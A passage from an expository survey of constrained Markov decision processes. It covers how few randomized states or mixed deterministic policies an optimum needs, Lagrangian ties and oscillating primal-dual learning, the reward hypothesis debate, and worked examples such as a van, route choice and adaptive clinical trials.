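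The unichain assumption matters for states where the system spends a zero fraction of its time in the long run. The system may still pass through such a state early on, and the linear program does not specify an action for it. In a unichain model any action works there, because the system ends up in the same recurrent class regardless. For the same reason, the long-run averages do not depend on the starting state. Without the assumption, a bad choice of action in one of these states could trap the system in the wrong recurrent class.

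The sensor problem of Sun and Pappas violates the assumption. A deterministic scheduler may stop updating one source for good. The receiver's last estimate of that source then stays frozen, so the long-run behaviour depends on what that estimate was. Sun and Pappas therefore count pairs, each made up of a deterministic policy and one of its recurrent classes, rather than randomized states. They show that r + 1 such pairs are enough when the binding constraints amount to r independent ones. The scheduler draws a pair once, steers the system into the recurrent class and then follows the policy. The steering takes a finite number of steps on average and does not affect the long-run averages.

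Ross's counting argument also works for other objectives. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) concerns conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a given share of the worst outcomes. Its linear program has at most |S| + 2 independent constraints, so some optimal solution has at most |S| + 2 nonzero variables. One of these is an auxiliary variable that must be positive at the optimum, which leaves at most |S| + 1 for the states' actions. Under the paper's assumptions, the system visits every state, so each state needs at least one of these variables, and at most one state can have two actions.

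With infinitely many states, there are infinitely many flow equations, so the bound |S| + K is infinite. Borkar (1994), in *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints*, nevertheless extended Ross's result to countable state spaces, again for long-run averages. Under very general conditions, a problem with m constraints has an optimal stationary policy that needs at most m randomizations.

A geometric version of the argument shows why the number of states need not matter. The set of occupancy measures without cost limits is convex, and its boundary consists of faces, such as corners, edges and flat sides. Suppose that a corner of the constrained set, where r independent constraints bind, lay inside a face of more than r dimensions. Some direction within this face would leave all r constraints unchanged, so one could move slightly either way along it and stay feasible. The point would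 then be midway between two other feasible points, so it could not be a corner. The corner must therefore lie inside a face of at most r dimensions, however many dimensions the whole set has. Sun and Pappas use this argument in their finite model. It also explains the r + 1 in their result, because by Carathéodory's theorem every point of an r-dimensional polytope is an average of at most r + 1 of its corners, and the corners belong to deterministic policies.

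Feinberg and Shwartz proved the result for discounted rewards with countably many states. The action sets may be infinite but must be compact, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded. Transition probabilities must vary continuously with the action, and rewards must be upper semicontinuous, so that a reward never drops suddenly at the limit of a sequence of actions. Conditions like these ensure that an optimum exists. Feinberg and Shwartz note that several special cases of the bound were already known.

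Altman's 1999 monograph collects these results. It covers the number of randomizations for finite discounted and average problems, then returns to it for infinite problems in a chapter on approximating large state spaces by smaller ones.

### General state spaces

In many models the state is a position, a temperature or a price, which can take a continuum of values. Occupancy measures and linear programs can also be used in such models. *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces* (Guo and Song, 2011) uses occupancy measures to prove that, under suitable conditions, an optimal policy exists for continuous-time models with very general sets of states and actions. It also formulates the problem as a linear program.

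In October 2025, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau bounded the randomization that such models need in discrete time, in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*. They allow any measurable state space, which is about as general as probability theory permits, and do not need rewards or transitions to be continuous. They assume that the model is uniformly absorbing, which means that the process eventually enters a set of states where it stays and earns nothing more, and that the expected time spent outside this set after step n shrinks to zero at a common rate for all policies. Discounted problems meet this condition if we treat 1 − γ as the chance of stopping after each step. Under every policy, the process is then still running after t steps with probability γᵗ, and the sum of these probabilities from step n on is γⁿ/(1−γ), which tends to zero as n grows.

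Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's result concerns chattering policies, a term from optimal control theory. A chattering policy of order p combines p deterministic stationary policies and gives each of them a probability in every state. On each visit to a state, the decision-maker draws one of the p policies with that state's probabilities and takes the action it prescribes. They prove that for any d criteria, each the expected total of a bounded reward or cost, every policy can be replaced by a chattering policy of order d + 1 with exactly the same d totals. As far as they know, this was new even for d = 1.

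The proof begins with extreme points, which are points that do not lie between two other points of a set, like the corners of a polygon. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau show that every line meets the set of occupancy measures in a closed and bounded segment. This property replaces the boundedness used in the finite proof and lets them apply a general theorem about convex sets, by which every extreme point of a slice cut out by p linear equations is an average of at most p + 1 extreme points of the whole set. The extreme points of the whole set come from deterministic stationary policies, so their average comes from a chattering policy of order p + 1. Combined with a weaker result for time-dependent policies, this shows that chattering policies of order d + 1 achieve all combinations of totals except perhaps some on the boundary. To handle a point on the boundary, they restrict the available policies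 until the point is no longer on the boundary of what those policies can achieve.

For a problem with K cost limits, d equals K + 1, because the reward is a criterion too. The theorem then gives a bound of K + 2 deterministic policies, one more than the bound for an optimum, because d + 1 policies must be enough to match any policy, not just an optimal one. The van has two criteria, fuel and reward. A wasteful driver with a fuel use of 1 and a reward of 2.8 lies inside the triangle of achievable points, and matching those totals takes an average of all three corners. An optimal driver is always on the upper boundary, where two corners are enough.

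On a finite state space, the chattering theorem is also weaker than the classical one because it limits how many actions a policy uses in each state, but not how many states the policy randomizes in. With one cost limit, a chattering policy might randomize between two actions in every state. On a continuum, counting randomized states often makes no sense, because each single state may have probability zero, and changing the policy in finitely many such states would change none of the totals. In atomless models, where the starting distribution and all transitions give every single state probability zero, for every policy there is a deterministic stationary policy with the same totals.

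The state-dependent probabilities are unnecessary. A December 2025 follow-up, *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025), shows for the same class of models that mixing d + 1 deterministic stationary policies with fixed weights can match any policy's d totals, so choosing one of these policies at random at the start is enough. It also characterizes the smallest number of deterministic policies needed for a given combination of totals.

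## The case for randomizing in a few states

When a limit really applies to an average, the most direct response to a randomized optimum is to use it. For example, a transmitter with a limit on average power can exceed that level in some time slots as long as its average stays within the limit. No other policy that meets the limit earns more than the randomized optimum, even if it uses memory. A linear program finds this optimum in polynomial time, whereas nobody knows a comparably fast general method for finding the best deterministic stationary policy. The theorem also shows that the decision-maker needs to randomize in only a few states.

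People who take this view also prefer stating a limit to tuning a penalty. Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie (2024), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials*, point out that a designer knows beforehand that a new constraint will shrink the set of permitted policies. The effect of a new penalty is harder to foresee.

### A clinical trial with limits on error rates

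A conventional trial of two treatments assigns each participant by coin toss, so about half receive the worse treatment. A response-adaptive trial uses the results so far to shift assignments towards the treatment that seems better. This helps the participants, but it may leave one group too small for a reliable final comparison.

Baas and colleagues treat the assignment problem as a CMDP. The state records how many participants have received each treatment and how many of them it has helped. Each action assigns a treatment to the next participant, and the reward is the expected number of successes. One constraint caps the probability of declaring a difference when the treatments are equally good, and another requires a minimum probability of detecting a real difference. Both probabilities are taken over all possible outcomes of the trial, so the result of a single trial can't satisfy or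 violate the constraints.

The constraints and the objective rest on different assumptions about the treatments. The first constraint assumes equal success rates, while the objective averages over all pairs of rates. A CMDP has only one set of transition probabilities, so the constraints need converting. Under any assumption c, the probability that the trial reaches state x is a product

g(x) q_c(x),

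where g depends only on the assignment rule and q_c only on the assumption. If q belongs to the assumption used for the objective, multiplying a cost in state x by q_c(x)/q(x) turns its expectation under c into an expectation under the objective's assumption. Both constraints are then linear in one occupancy measure, and the theorem applies. A trial with 75 participants has about 1.4 million states in which someone has to choose a treatment, and some optimal rule randomizes in at most two of them.

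In their main tests, Baas and colleagues add more randomness by capping the probability of either treatment at 95 percent. The cap reduces bias in the estimates and makes it harder to select participants for a particular treatment. The theorem's count then covers the states where the rule mixes its two extreme settings, 5 and 95 percent.

The table gives the expected number of successes when all pairs of success rates are equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption, assigning treatments by coin toss helps half the participants on average. The earlier adaptive method assigns the favoured treatment with probability 90 percent and penalizes trials that leave one group with fewer than 15 percent of the participants.

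| Participants | Coin toss | Earlier adaptive method | CMDP, limits on error rates | CMDP, also limits on estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 45.4 |
| 200 | 100 | 122 | 128 | 123 |

With limits on error rates alone, the CMDP rule helps 1.6 more participants than the earlier method in the smaller trial and 6 more in the larger one, but it estimates the difference between the treatments less accurately. When Baas and colleagues also keep the estimation error in each of 25 regions of possible success rates close to that of the earlier method, most of the gain disappears, so most of the extra successes come from accepting less accurate estimates. On a laptop, the rules with two limits took 7 seconds and 5 minutes to compute, and the last rule in the table took more than 5 hours.

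These rules are not exactly optimal. To save time, Baas and colleagues give each constraint a penalty weight, solve the resulting unconstrained problem, and raise the weights until the rule complies. For the two-limit rules, this loses less than 0.01 expected successes in either trial, presumably because, with more than a million states, a small change in a weight alters only a few unlikely assignments. Exact mixing adds almost nothing here, and the trial is better evidence for stating limits than for randomizing in particular states.

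### The tie at the optimal price

In small problems, the same shortcut can be expensive. Take the traveller who chooses between the slow, medium and fast routes. Only the time limit is active, so we can set the price of fuel to zero and charge a price λ per unit of time. The routes then cost

slow: 1 + 7λ,

medium: 7 + 4λ,

fast: 5 + 2λ.

The slow route is cheapest when λ is below 0.8, and the fast route is cheapest when λ is above 0.8. At 0.8, both cost 6.6 and the medium route costs 10.2. If we subtract 4, the value of the traveller's allowance of 5 units of time, we get 2.6, which is the money cost of the optimal random choice. At any other λ, the lowest total after subtracting the allowance's value is smaller, so 0.8 is the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

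At this penalty rate, every mixture of the slow and fast routes is optimal, including always taking one of them. But always taking the slow route breaks the time limit, and always taking the fast route leaves 3 units of time unused and breaks the fuel limit.

Such ties are unavoidable, because when the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, a random choice can be optimal only if all its actions tie for the lowest value of the penalized objective. So if the constrained optimum has to randomize, the penalized problem also has deterministic optima, and a solver may return any of them.

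At the optimal penalty on the limited quantity, the slow and fast actions tie, and the limit then fixes the proportions at 60 percent slow and 40 percent fast. Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm, CARL, uses this principle. It finds the optimal penalties by solving a series of unconstrained problems, collects all the actions that tie at those penalties, and combines them into a policy that meets the limits. CARL solved 1264 of 1290 benchmark problems, while the best earlier methods, which use linear programs, solved 808.

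In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári explains the tie by comparing it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. Only playing each move with probability 1/3 protects her when Bob can change his strategy.

The traveller plays a similar game against an opponent who sets the price of time, λ, to maximize the total, money + λ(time − 5). If the traveller takes the slow route, the total is 1 + 2λ, so the opponent raises the price without limit. If the traveller takes the fast route, the total is 5 − 3λ, so the opponent lowers the price to zero. With the 60–40 mixture, the expected time is 5, so the expected total is 2.6 at every price.

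Fixed prices can still force the traveller to comply. At 10 per unit of time and 5.75 per unit of fuel, the slow and fast routes each total 76.75 and the medium route totals 75.75. The medium route is then the only optimum, but it costs 7 in money. No fixed prices make the 60–40 mixture the only optimum.

### What a single reward cannot express

The same argument applies to any single reward on states and actions, because some deterministic policy is always optimal for it. A designer therefore cannot adjust such a reward so that a learning program does best only by randomizing, and can at best make randomizing as good as the best deterministic policy.

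*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot moves between a central region and two outer ones. From the centre, it moves to one of the outer regions. From an outer region, it either stays or returns to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. An optimal policy chooses between the two moves with probability 1/2 each in every region, so the robot spends a third of its time in each. A deterministic stationary policy always leaves the centre in the same direction, so in the long run the robot spends no time in at least one outer region.

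Suppose the designer instead rewards the robot for its time in each region. If the reward in the central region is 1, the optimal multipliers for the outer regions are also 1. The robot then receives the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal, including staying in one outer region forever.

Examples like this are relevant to the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári grants that the hypothesis may be good advice about research, since simple problems deserve attention first. But he finds it limiting as a claim that one reward is enough for any problem, unless the problem has no constraints on expected totals.

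Defenders can answer that a constrained objective isn't a coherent goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues describe a goal as preferences between probability distributions over histories. They prove that a single reward, with a discount that may depend on the latest observation and action, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, and the fifth governs how preferences change when the same event comes first in two histories. They also show by example that constrained objectives can violate two of the first four, independence and continuity.

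The traveller's preferences violate both. Independence requires that a preference for A over B survive when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option. The traveller prefers the medium route to the slow one, which takes too long. Now let a fair coin replace either choice by the fast route:

| Fair coin between | Money | Fuel | Time | Meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and fast | 6 | 7 | 3 | No |
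| Slow and fast | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | Yes |

The preference reverses, because the slow route's low fuel use offsets the fast route's high fuel use.

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. In this example, A is the 60–40 mixture, B is the medium route and C is the slow route. A already uses all the time allowed, so adding any chance of C breaks the limit and makes the result worse than B. The only other option is A itself, which is better than B, so no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

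Bowling and colleagues use their theorem to state what the hypothesis requires, without endorsing or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who writes down a single reward accepts all five axioms and should ask whether they suit the purpose. Independence is reasonable for someone who cares only about how each trip turns out. It is less reasonable for a regulator who limits the error rate of a testing procedure, because only the procedure as a whole has an error rate. The defenders' reply is therefore strongest where the limit on an average was only a stand-in for a concern about individual outcomes, and in those cases the argument for using the randomized optimum is also weaker.

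### Why learning swings between too much and too little

A linear program requires the transition probabilities. When these are unknown or the problem is too large, researchers often use primal-dual learning, which alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight and adjusting that weight. The weight rises when the policy exceeds the constraint's limit and falls when the policy is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that adjusting the weight too slowly leaves the policy in violation of the limit, while adjusting it too strongly makes the policy needlessly cautious.

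The tie makes these swings hard to avoid. Suppose the traveller always takes the route that is cheapest at the current price, then changes the price by 0.1 times the difference between the time used and the limit of 5. The fuel limit is inactive, so we can ignore it. Starting from a price of 0.65, the process goes as follows.

| Trip | Price of time | Route | Time used | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
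| 1 | 0.65 | Slow | 7 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.85 | Fast | 2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.55 | Slow | 7 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | Slow | 7 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.95 | Fast | 2 | −0.3 |

The price then returns to 0.65 and the cycle repeats forever. Smaller steps bring the price closer to 0.8, but the traveller still switches between the two routes. Whenever learning stops, the final policy is either always slow or always fast.

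The average over the cycle is still right. The traveller takes the slow route on three trips out of five, and on average uses 5 units of time and pays 2.6 per trip. This follows from the price rule, under which each slow trip raises the price by 0.2 and each fast trip lowers it by 0.3. The price can stay within a bounded range only if these changes cancel in the long run, which requires three slow trips for every two fast ones.

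With several states, one has to average the occupancy measures rather than the action probabilities, because expected totals are not linear in the action probabilities. The usual way to do this is to store every policy produced during learning and draw one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may itself violate the constraints badly.

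Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the swings continue. They train a policy that takes the current prices as an extra input, and keep updating the prices while the system is in use. Under their assumptions, the long-run averages meet every limit with probability one, and the reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The traveller in the table does much the same by switching routes as the price changes. This method suits long-running processes, but a single trip is too short for the swings to average out.

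### Methods whose final policy is good

The algorithm must deal with the tie to produce a single stationary policy that is good when learning stops. Szepesvári proposes adjusting the price much faster than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, where the optimum takes each action half the time, the policy converges when its step sizes shrink like 1/k and the price's shrink like 1/√k. Even in this simple case, the policy oscillates before it settles. If the step sizes are swapped, it keeps jumping between its two extremes. Most papers on such two-speed methods at the time moved the price slowly. Szepesvári adds that he had not seen a complete proof that his ordering works.

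Another remedy is to change the objective so that the tie disappears. Entropy regularization pays the decision-maker a small bonus for spreading probability over several actions. The bonus depends on the policy's probabilities, so it isn't a reward on states and actions, and the argument about deterministic optima no longer applies. For the traveller, a bonus of weight τ gives

Pr(slow) / Pr(fast) = exp((4 − 5λ)/τ).

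With τ = 0.1, a price of about 0.792 makes the 60–40 mixture the unique best choice, apart from a negligible chance of the medium route. The policy now changes smoothly but still steeply with the price. At a price of 0.75, the traveller takes the slow route 92 percent of the time. Reducing τ brings the regularized optimum closer to the true one but makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the price, so high accuracy is hard to achieve.

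Researchers working on this problem seek last-iterate guarantees, which apply to the final policy rather than the average of all the policies produced during training. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the goal as guarantees that cover several constraints and do not get worse as the numbers of states and actions grow. Some earlier methods have guarantees only for the average, and others only for a single constraint.

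Lu and colleagues, in October 2026, combine the entropy bonus with a small quadratic charge on the prices themselves. Each round makes one policy update and one price update. If learning starts from a nearly optimal policy for the initial prices, the number of policy updates needed to bring both the loss of reward and the violations down to order ε grows no faster than

1/ε^3.5,

up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error then multiplies the bound by about 11. From an arbitrary starting policy, the bound is 1/ε^5. With K policy updates per price update the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, which approaches 2 as K grows, but each price update then takes more work.

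For comparison, Lu and colleagues list an earlier method for fixed-length problems with several constraints, which has a bound of 1/ε^10. Many other methods with guarantees assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The van example violates this assumption because the van always starts on time, and changing the starting distribution to fix this would change the optimal policy. The new result doesn't need this assumption, but it does require that some policy stay strictly within every limit.

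In one test, the optimal policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. A standard primal-dual method was still oscillating after 1,000 rounds, while the new method settled at the optimum. The new method also converged faster than five others on two grid worlds of 21 and 25 states. Both grid worlds are small, and each run is equally likely to start in any state, so these tests don't show how the method performs when the assumption about starting states fails.

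For larger problems with neural networks, researchers mostly try to damp the swings. PID methods, borrowed from engineering, adjust the penalty weight based on the size and rate of change of the violation as well as its accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further and estimates the disturbances that push the constrained quantity off target. It reports less oscillation in simulated tasks and leaves tests on real robots to future work.

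Augmented Lagrangian methods add a squared penalty for missing the limit. If the penalty applies to expected time, it breaks the traveller's tie at a Lagrange multiplier of 0.8, because only the 60–40 mixture of slow and fast uses exactly 5 units. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) compares standard and augmented versions of its learning method and finds that the augmented version has steadier multipliers and reaches the safety threshold sooner. Steadier multipliers make training more reliable, but they don't guarantee that the final policy mixes its actions in the optimal proportions.

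## The case for drawing one deterministic policy at the start

A decision-maker can earn the same reward as the optimal randomized policy by using a mixed policy, which draws one deterministic policy at random before the episode begins and follows it throughout. Within an episode, the same state therefore always leads to the same action. With K cost limits, the draw needs at most K + 1 policies. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, in their December 2025 paper, consider mixed policies advantageous because they are easy to generate.

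### Why K + 1 policies are enough

List every deterministic stationary policy φ with its expected reward and its K expected costs. If a draw picks φ with probability α(φ), its expected totals are the weighted averages of the policies' totals. The best draw therefore solves another linear program:

maximize Σ_φ α(φ) reward(φ)

subject to

Σ_φ α(φ) cost_k(φ) ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K,

Σ_φ α(φ) = 1, and α(φ) ≥ 0 for every φ.

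Apart from the sign conditions, this program has only K + 1 constraints. Counting positive variables as in the theorem on randomized states shows that some optimal draw chooses among at most m + 1 policies, where m is the number of active limits. No policy of any kind can do better, because every occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* contains the K + 1 bound for discounted problems with countably many states. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) proves the bound for more general state spaces, assuming that continuity conditions hold and some policy meets the limits.

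The drawback of this program is that it has a variable for every deterministic policy, and 20 states with two actions each give more than a million policies. A solver can avoid listing them all by using column generation, as *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) does. The solver keeps a few policies, finds the best draw among them, and uses the multipliers from that solution as penalty weights on the constrained quantities. It then solves the unconstrained problem with those penalties. If the resulting policy beats the current ones, the solver adds it and repeats. Otherwise, the current draw is optimal.

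Suppose the van has a fuel limit of 0.4 and the search starts with two policies, "never hurry" and "always hurry". The driver can draw "always hurry" with probability 0.1, which uses 0.4 units of fuel on average and earns 2.2. Moving between these policies gains 0.5 units of reward per unit of fuel, so the price of fuel is 0.5. "Hurry whenever late" earns 3.2 and uses 0.8 units of fuel, so at this price it is worth 3.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.8, while the two current policies are worth 2 each. After we add it, the best option is to flip a fair coin between "never hurry" and "hurry whenever late", which earns 2.6 on average and raises the price to 1.5. No policy is worth more than 2 at the new price, so the search ends.

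The method is most useful when good deterministic policies have a simple form. In a multi-armed bandit, a decision-maker works on one of several projects at a time, and only that project changes state. Without cost limits, a priority rule is optimal. This rule ranks all states of all projects in one list, and the decision-maker always works on the project whose current state ranks highest. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* shows that with K cost limits, a random draw among K + 1 priority rules is optimal. The occupancy program for the same problem has a row for every combination of project states, or ten billion rows for ten projects with ten states each.

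### Splitting a randomized policy

One can also start from a randomized stationary optimum and convert it into a draw. Suppose that the policy π randomizes in a state y. For each action a, consider the policy that always takes a in y and agrees with π everywhere else. To split π at y is to find weights for these policies such that a draw among them has the same occupancy measure as π. Denardo and colleagues give the formula

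weight(a) = Q(y,a) / q_a(y).

Here Q(y,a) is the entry of π's occupancy measure for state y and action a, and q_a(y) is the expected discounted number of visits to y when the decision-maker always takes a there. If π reaches y, the weights are unique.

The formula is the only candidate because just one policy in the draw ever uses the pair (y,a). It contributes weight(a) × q_a(y), which has to equal Q(y,a). To see that the weights add up to 1, let f be the expected discount at the first visit to y, and let ρ_a be the expected discount from one visit to the next when the decision-maker takes a, counting zero if there is no next visit. Then

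q_a(y) = f / (1 − ρ_a),

Q(y,a) = π(a|y) f / (1 − Σ_b π(b|y) ρ_b).

Dividing the second line by the first gives

weight(a) = π(a|y)(1 − ρ_a) / Σ_b π(b|y)(1 − ρ_b).

These fractions add up to 1. The rest of the occupancy measure also matches, because each use of a in y leads, on average, to the same visits elsewhere before the next return to y.

The last formula also shows why a weight can differ from the probability it replaces. If an action soon leads back to y, its ρ_a is close to 1 and its weight is small, because drawing that action once produces many visits to y.

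Take a process that starts in y, with a discount factor of 0.9. The action "stay" returns it to y, and "exit" takes it away for good. A decision-maker who tosses a fair coin at each visit makes

1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 20/11

discounted visits on average, so Q(y,stay) and Q(y,exit) are both 10/11. Always staying gives 10 visits, and always exiting gives one. Hence

weight(stay) = (10/11) / 10 = 1/11,

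weight(exit) = (10/11) / 1 = 10/11.

Drawing "always stay" with the coin's probability of one half would give 5.5 discounted visits on average, about three times the number allowed.

For the van, the formula converts a probability of 2/7 on each late leg into a fair coin toss before the round, since 0.4/0.8 and 1/2 both equal one half. The traveller choosing among three routes decides only once, so the weights remain 0.6 and 0.4.

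### Equal averages, different episodes

Policies with equal occupancy measures have equal expected totals, but their episodes can differ. With a coin toss at every visit, a quarter of episodes begin with "stay" followed by "exit". With one draw at the start this never happens, because a decision-maker who has stayed once will stay forever.

According to *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), a draw among stationary policies need not be equivalent to any stationary policy that randomizes, because after the initial draw the actions at different times are not independent given the states. For example, the first action in state y reveals which policy the decision-maker drew, and therefore every later action in y.

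Time-dependent policies can remove this difference. The decision-maker draws a number n at the start, with probability 1/2ⁿ, and exits on the nth visit. Every course of events has exactly the same probability as under repeated coin tosses, and the decision-maker still randomizes only once. This method requires a counter and an infinite list of policies. Denardo and colleagues cite the general theorem that every randomized policy that depends only on time and state is equivalent in this strong sense to a draw among deterministic policies of that kind. No such theorem holds for stationary policies, as "stay, then exit" shows.

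### Changing one state at a time

A policy that randomizes in several states can be split into deterministic policies. Denardo and colleagues start with any deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomized policy also uses. They give it as much weight as possible without using any state-action pair more often than the randomized policy does. This uses up at least one pair. They then switch to another action in that pair's state, give the new policy as much weight as possible, and repeat until no weight is left. A randomized policy that uses m actions beyond one per state needs at most m + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in exactly one state.

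As an example of the procedure, suppose a process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and never leaves that state. Each state has two actions, a and b. The discount factor is 1/2, so if the decision-maker always takes a, the expected discounted number of uses of a is 1 in each state. The policy to be split takes a with probability 0.3 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Weight | What it uses up |
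|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.3 | Action a in state 1 |
| b | a | 0.3 | Action a in state 2 |
| b | b | 0.4 | Everything left |

For a constrained problem, this means the policies in an optimal draw can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. When only one limit is active, the optimum needs at most two policies, which differ in a single state. The van's operator then has to compare only what the driver does when late under each policy.

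With more limits, the one-state property holds only if the chain may include policies of weight zero. Denardo and colleagues consider the same two states with a fair coin in each. The policy that takes a in both states gets a weight of 0.5, which uses up both state-action pairs at once, so the middle policy gets no weight. The decision-maker can then draw only two policies, and these differ in both states. Denardo and colleagues show that no other chain of three policies avoids this.

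Priority rules raise a similar difficulty, because a small change in behaviour can require a large change in the ranking. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* shows that with one limit, an optimal policy can randomize between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring entries. With two limits, the rankings may have to differ by more than such swaps. Suppose a decision-maker chooses once among three projects, wants the first as often as possible, and must choose the second with probability at least 0.3 and the third with probability at least 0.1. The optimal policy draws rankings headed by the first, second and third projects with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. However the other projects are ordered within each ranking, the three rankings cannot be arranged in a sequence where swapping two neighbouring entries turns each into the next.

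### How few policies are enough

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau proved in December 2025 that a draw among d + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy's d expected totals. The proof builds on their October result about chattering policies. It finds a chattering policy with the required totals and then moves to an extreme point of the set of occupancy measures with those totals. Such a point is an average of at most d + 1 deterministic policies.

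They also give a formula for the smallest number of policies needed, which is p + 1, where p is the lowest dimension of any face that contains an occupancy measure with the required totals. The formula is right for the van, whose occupancy measures form a triangle. A corner needs one policy, a point on an edge needs two, and the wasteful driver in the interior needs all three.

In general, however, the formula gives only an upper bound. In the example of two states with a fair coin in each, the occupancy measures form a square, with the four deterministic policies at its corners and the fair-coin policy at its centre. Suppose the required totals are the discounted uses of action a in each state. Only the centre has the right totals, and the smallest face that contains it is the whole square, so p is 2 and the formula gives three policies. But two are enough, because the centre is the midpoint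 of a diagonal, and a fair coin can choose between the policies at its ends. The proof assumes that the smallest face around a mixture contains only averages of the policies mixed, which holds for triangles but not for squares. The bound of d + 1 does not depend on this step.

### Randomizing only for a limited time

The policy in Feinberg and Shwartz's second theorem is a compromise between drawing once at the start and drawing again at every visit. It stops randomizing after some finite step N, and randomizing before then adds at most K actions.

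The idea first appeared in *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995), which deals with rewards and costs that have several discount factors. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Mixed Criteria* gives the example of the computer industry, where the price of components and the cost of processing power fall at different exponential rates. In such problems, a single occupancy measure does not determine all the total rewards and costs, and the best action can change with time. The terms with smaller discount factors fade relative to the others, which is roughly why the policy can eventually stop changing. The 1995 result was new even for a single discount factor.

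They preferred these policies partly as a matter of taste, calling the limit on randomization along every course of events a "pleasing aesthetic property".

In the stay-or-exit example, suppose each stay earns 1 and costs 1, and the expected discounted cost may be at most 10/11. Flipping a fair coin at every visit is then optimal, and so is drawing one policy at the start, with probability 1/11 for always staying and 10/11 for always exiting. A policy of the compromise type stays on the first visit with probability 10/11 and exits on every later visit. It has the same occupancy measure as the other two, because its expected discounted number of exits is also 1/11 + 0.9 × 10/11 = 10/11. If discounting only gives later steps less weight, the three policies compare as follows.

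| Policy | Random draws per episode | Episodes that exit at once | Episodes that never exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin at every visit | 2 on average | 1/2 | None |
| One draw between "always stay" and "always exit" | 1 | 10/11 | 1/11 |
| One draw on the first visit, then exit | 1 | 1/11 | None |

The last policy randomizes as little as the initial draw does, and it keeps the cost of every episode at or below 1. But the decision-maker has to know which visit it is, which a draw among stationary policies does not require. The theorem also establishes only that some finite N exists.

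### The draw decides the whole episode

The most obvious objection to an initial draw is that one random event decides everything that follows. If a limit is active and the policies in the draw have different expected costs, at least one of them must exceed the limit. Half of the van's rounds follow "hurry whenever late", which on average uses twice the allowance. Once the driver draws this policy, anyone who knows the result can expect a high-cost round. Repeated draws don't guarantee a low-cost round either, but later draws can offset earlier ones.

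A defender can reply that the limit applies to the average over all rounds, and that the draw meets this limit. With many rounds, an operator can even replace the draw with quotas, so that of every two vans, one never hurries and the other hurries whenever it is late. Their expected fuel use then averages exactly 0.4. The second view is strongest in this setting because each van follows a simple fixed rule and the fleet loses no reward.

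Zhou, Wei and Ying (2023), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, object to drawing from the policies stored during learning because such a mixture is close to optimal only on average over many episodes and may be far from optimal in each one. The same is true of a mixture of two policies like the van's, where one policy earns 2 instead of 2.6 and the other breaks the limit.

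Their own algorithm draws a deterministic policy only as an intermediate step. It first removes actions that an optimal policy doesn't need, which leaves a few states and times where the decision-maker has to randomize. It then learns weights for the deterministic policies that the remaining actions allow. Finally, it estimates how often the resulting mixture uses each action and divides, as in the occupancy formula, to obtain one policy that randomizes state by state. For problems that satisfy a separation condition, the reward lost during learning grows roughly like the square root of the number of episodes. The best earlier bound for a method that doesn't estimate transition probabilities grew like the 4/5 power of that number.

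The second step considers every combination of the remaining actions. Five random decisions between two actions each give 32 deterministic policies, although by the splitting theorem six are enough once the probabilities are known.

The objection is more serious for a system that never restarts. In the sensor problem of Sun and Pappas, the scheduler draws only once, and the limits apply to the weighted average of the policies' transmission frequencies, not to each policy separately. In their numerical example, the overall budget allows transmission in half of all time slots. Of the deterministic policies that are optimal for some penalty on transmission, some transmit more often than this and the rest less often. A scheduler that draws the more active policy exceeds the budget for as long as the system runs. The expected frequency is within the budget, but no later run with the less active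 policy can bring the average down.

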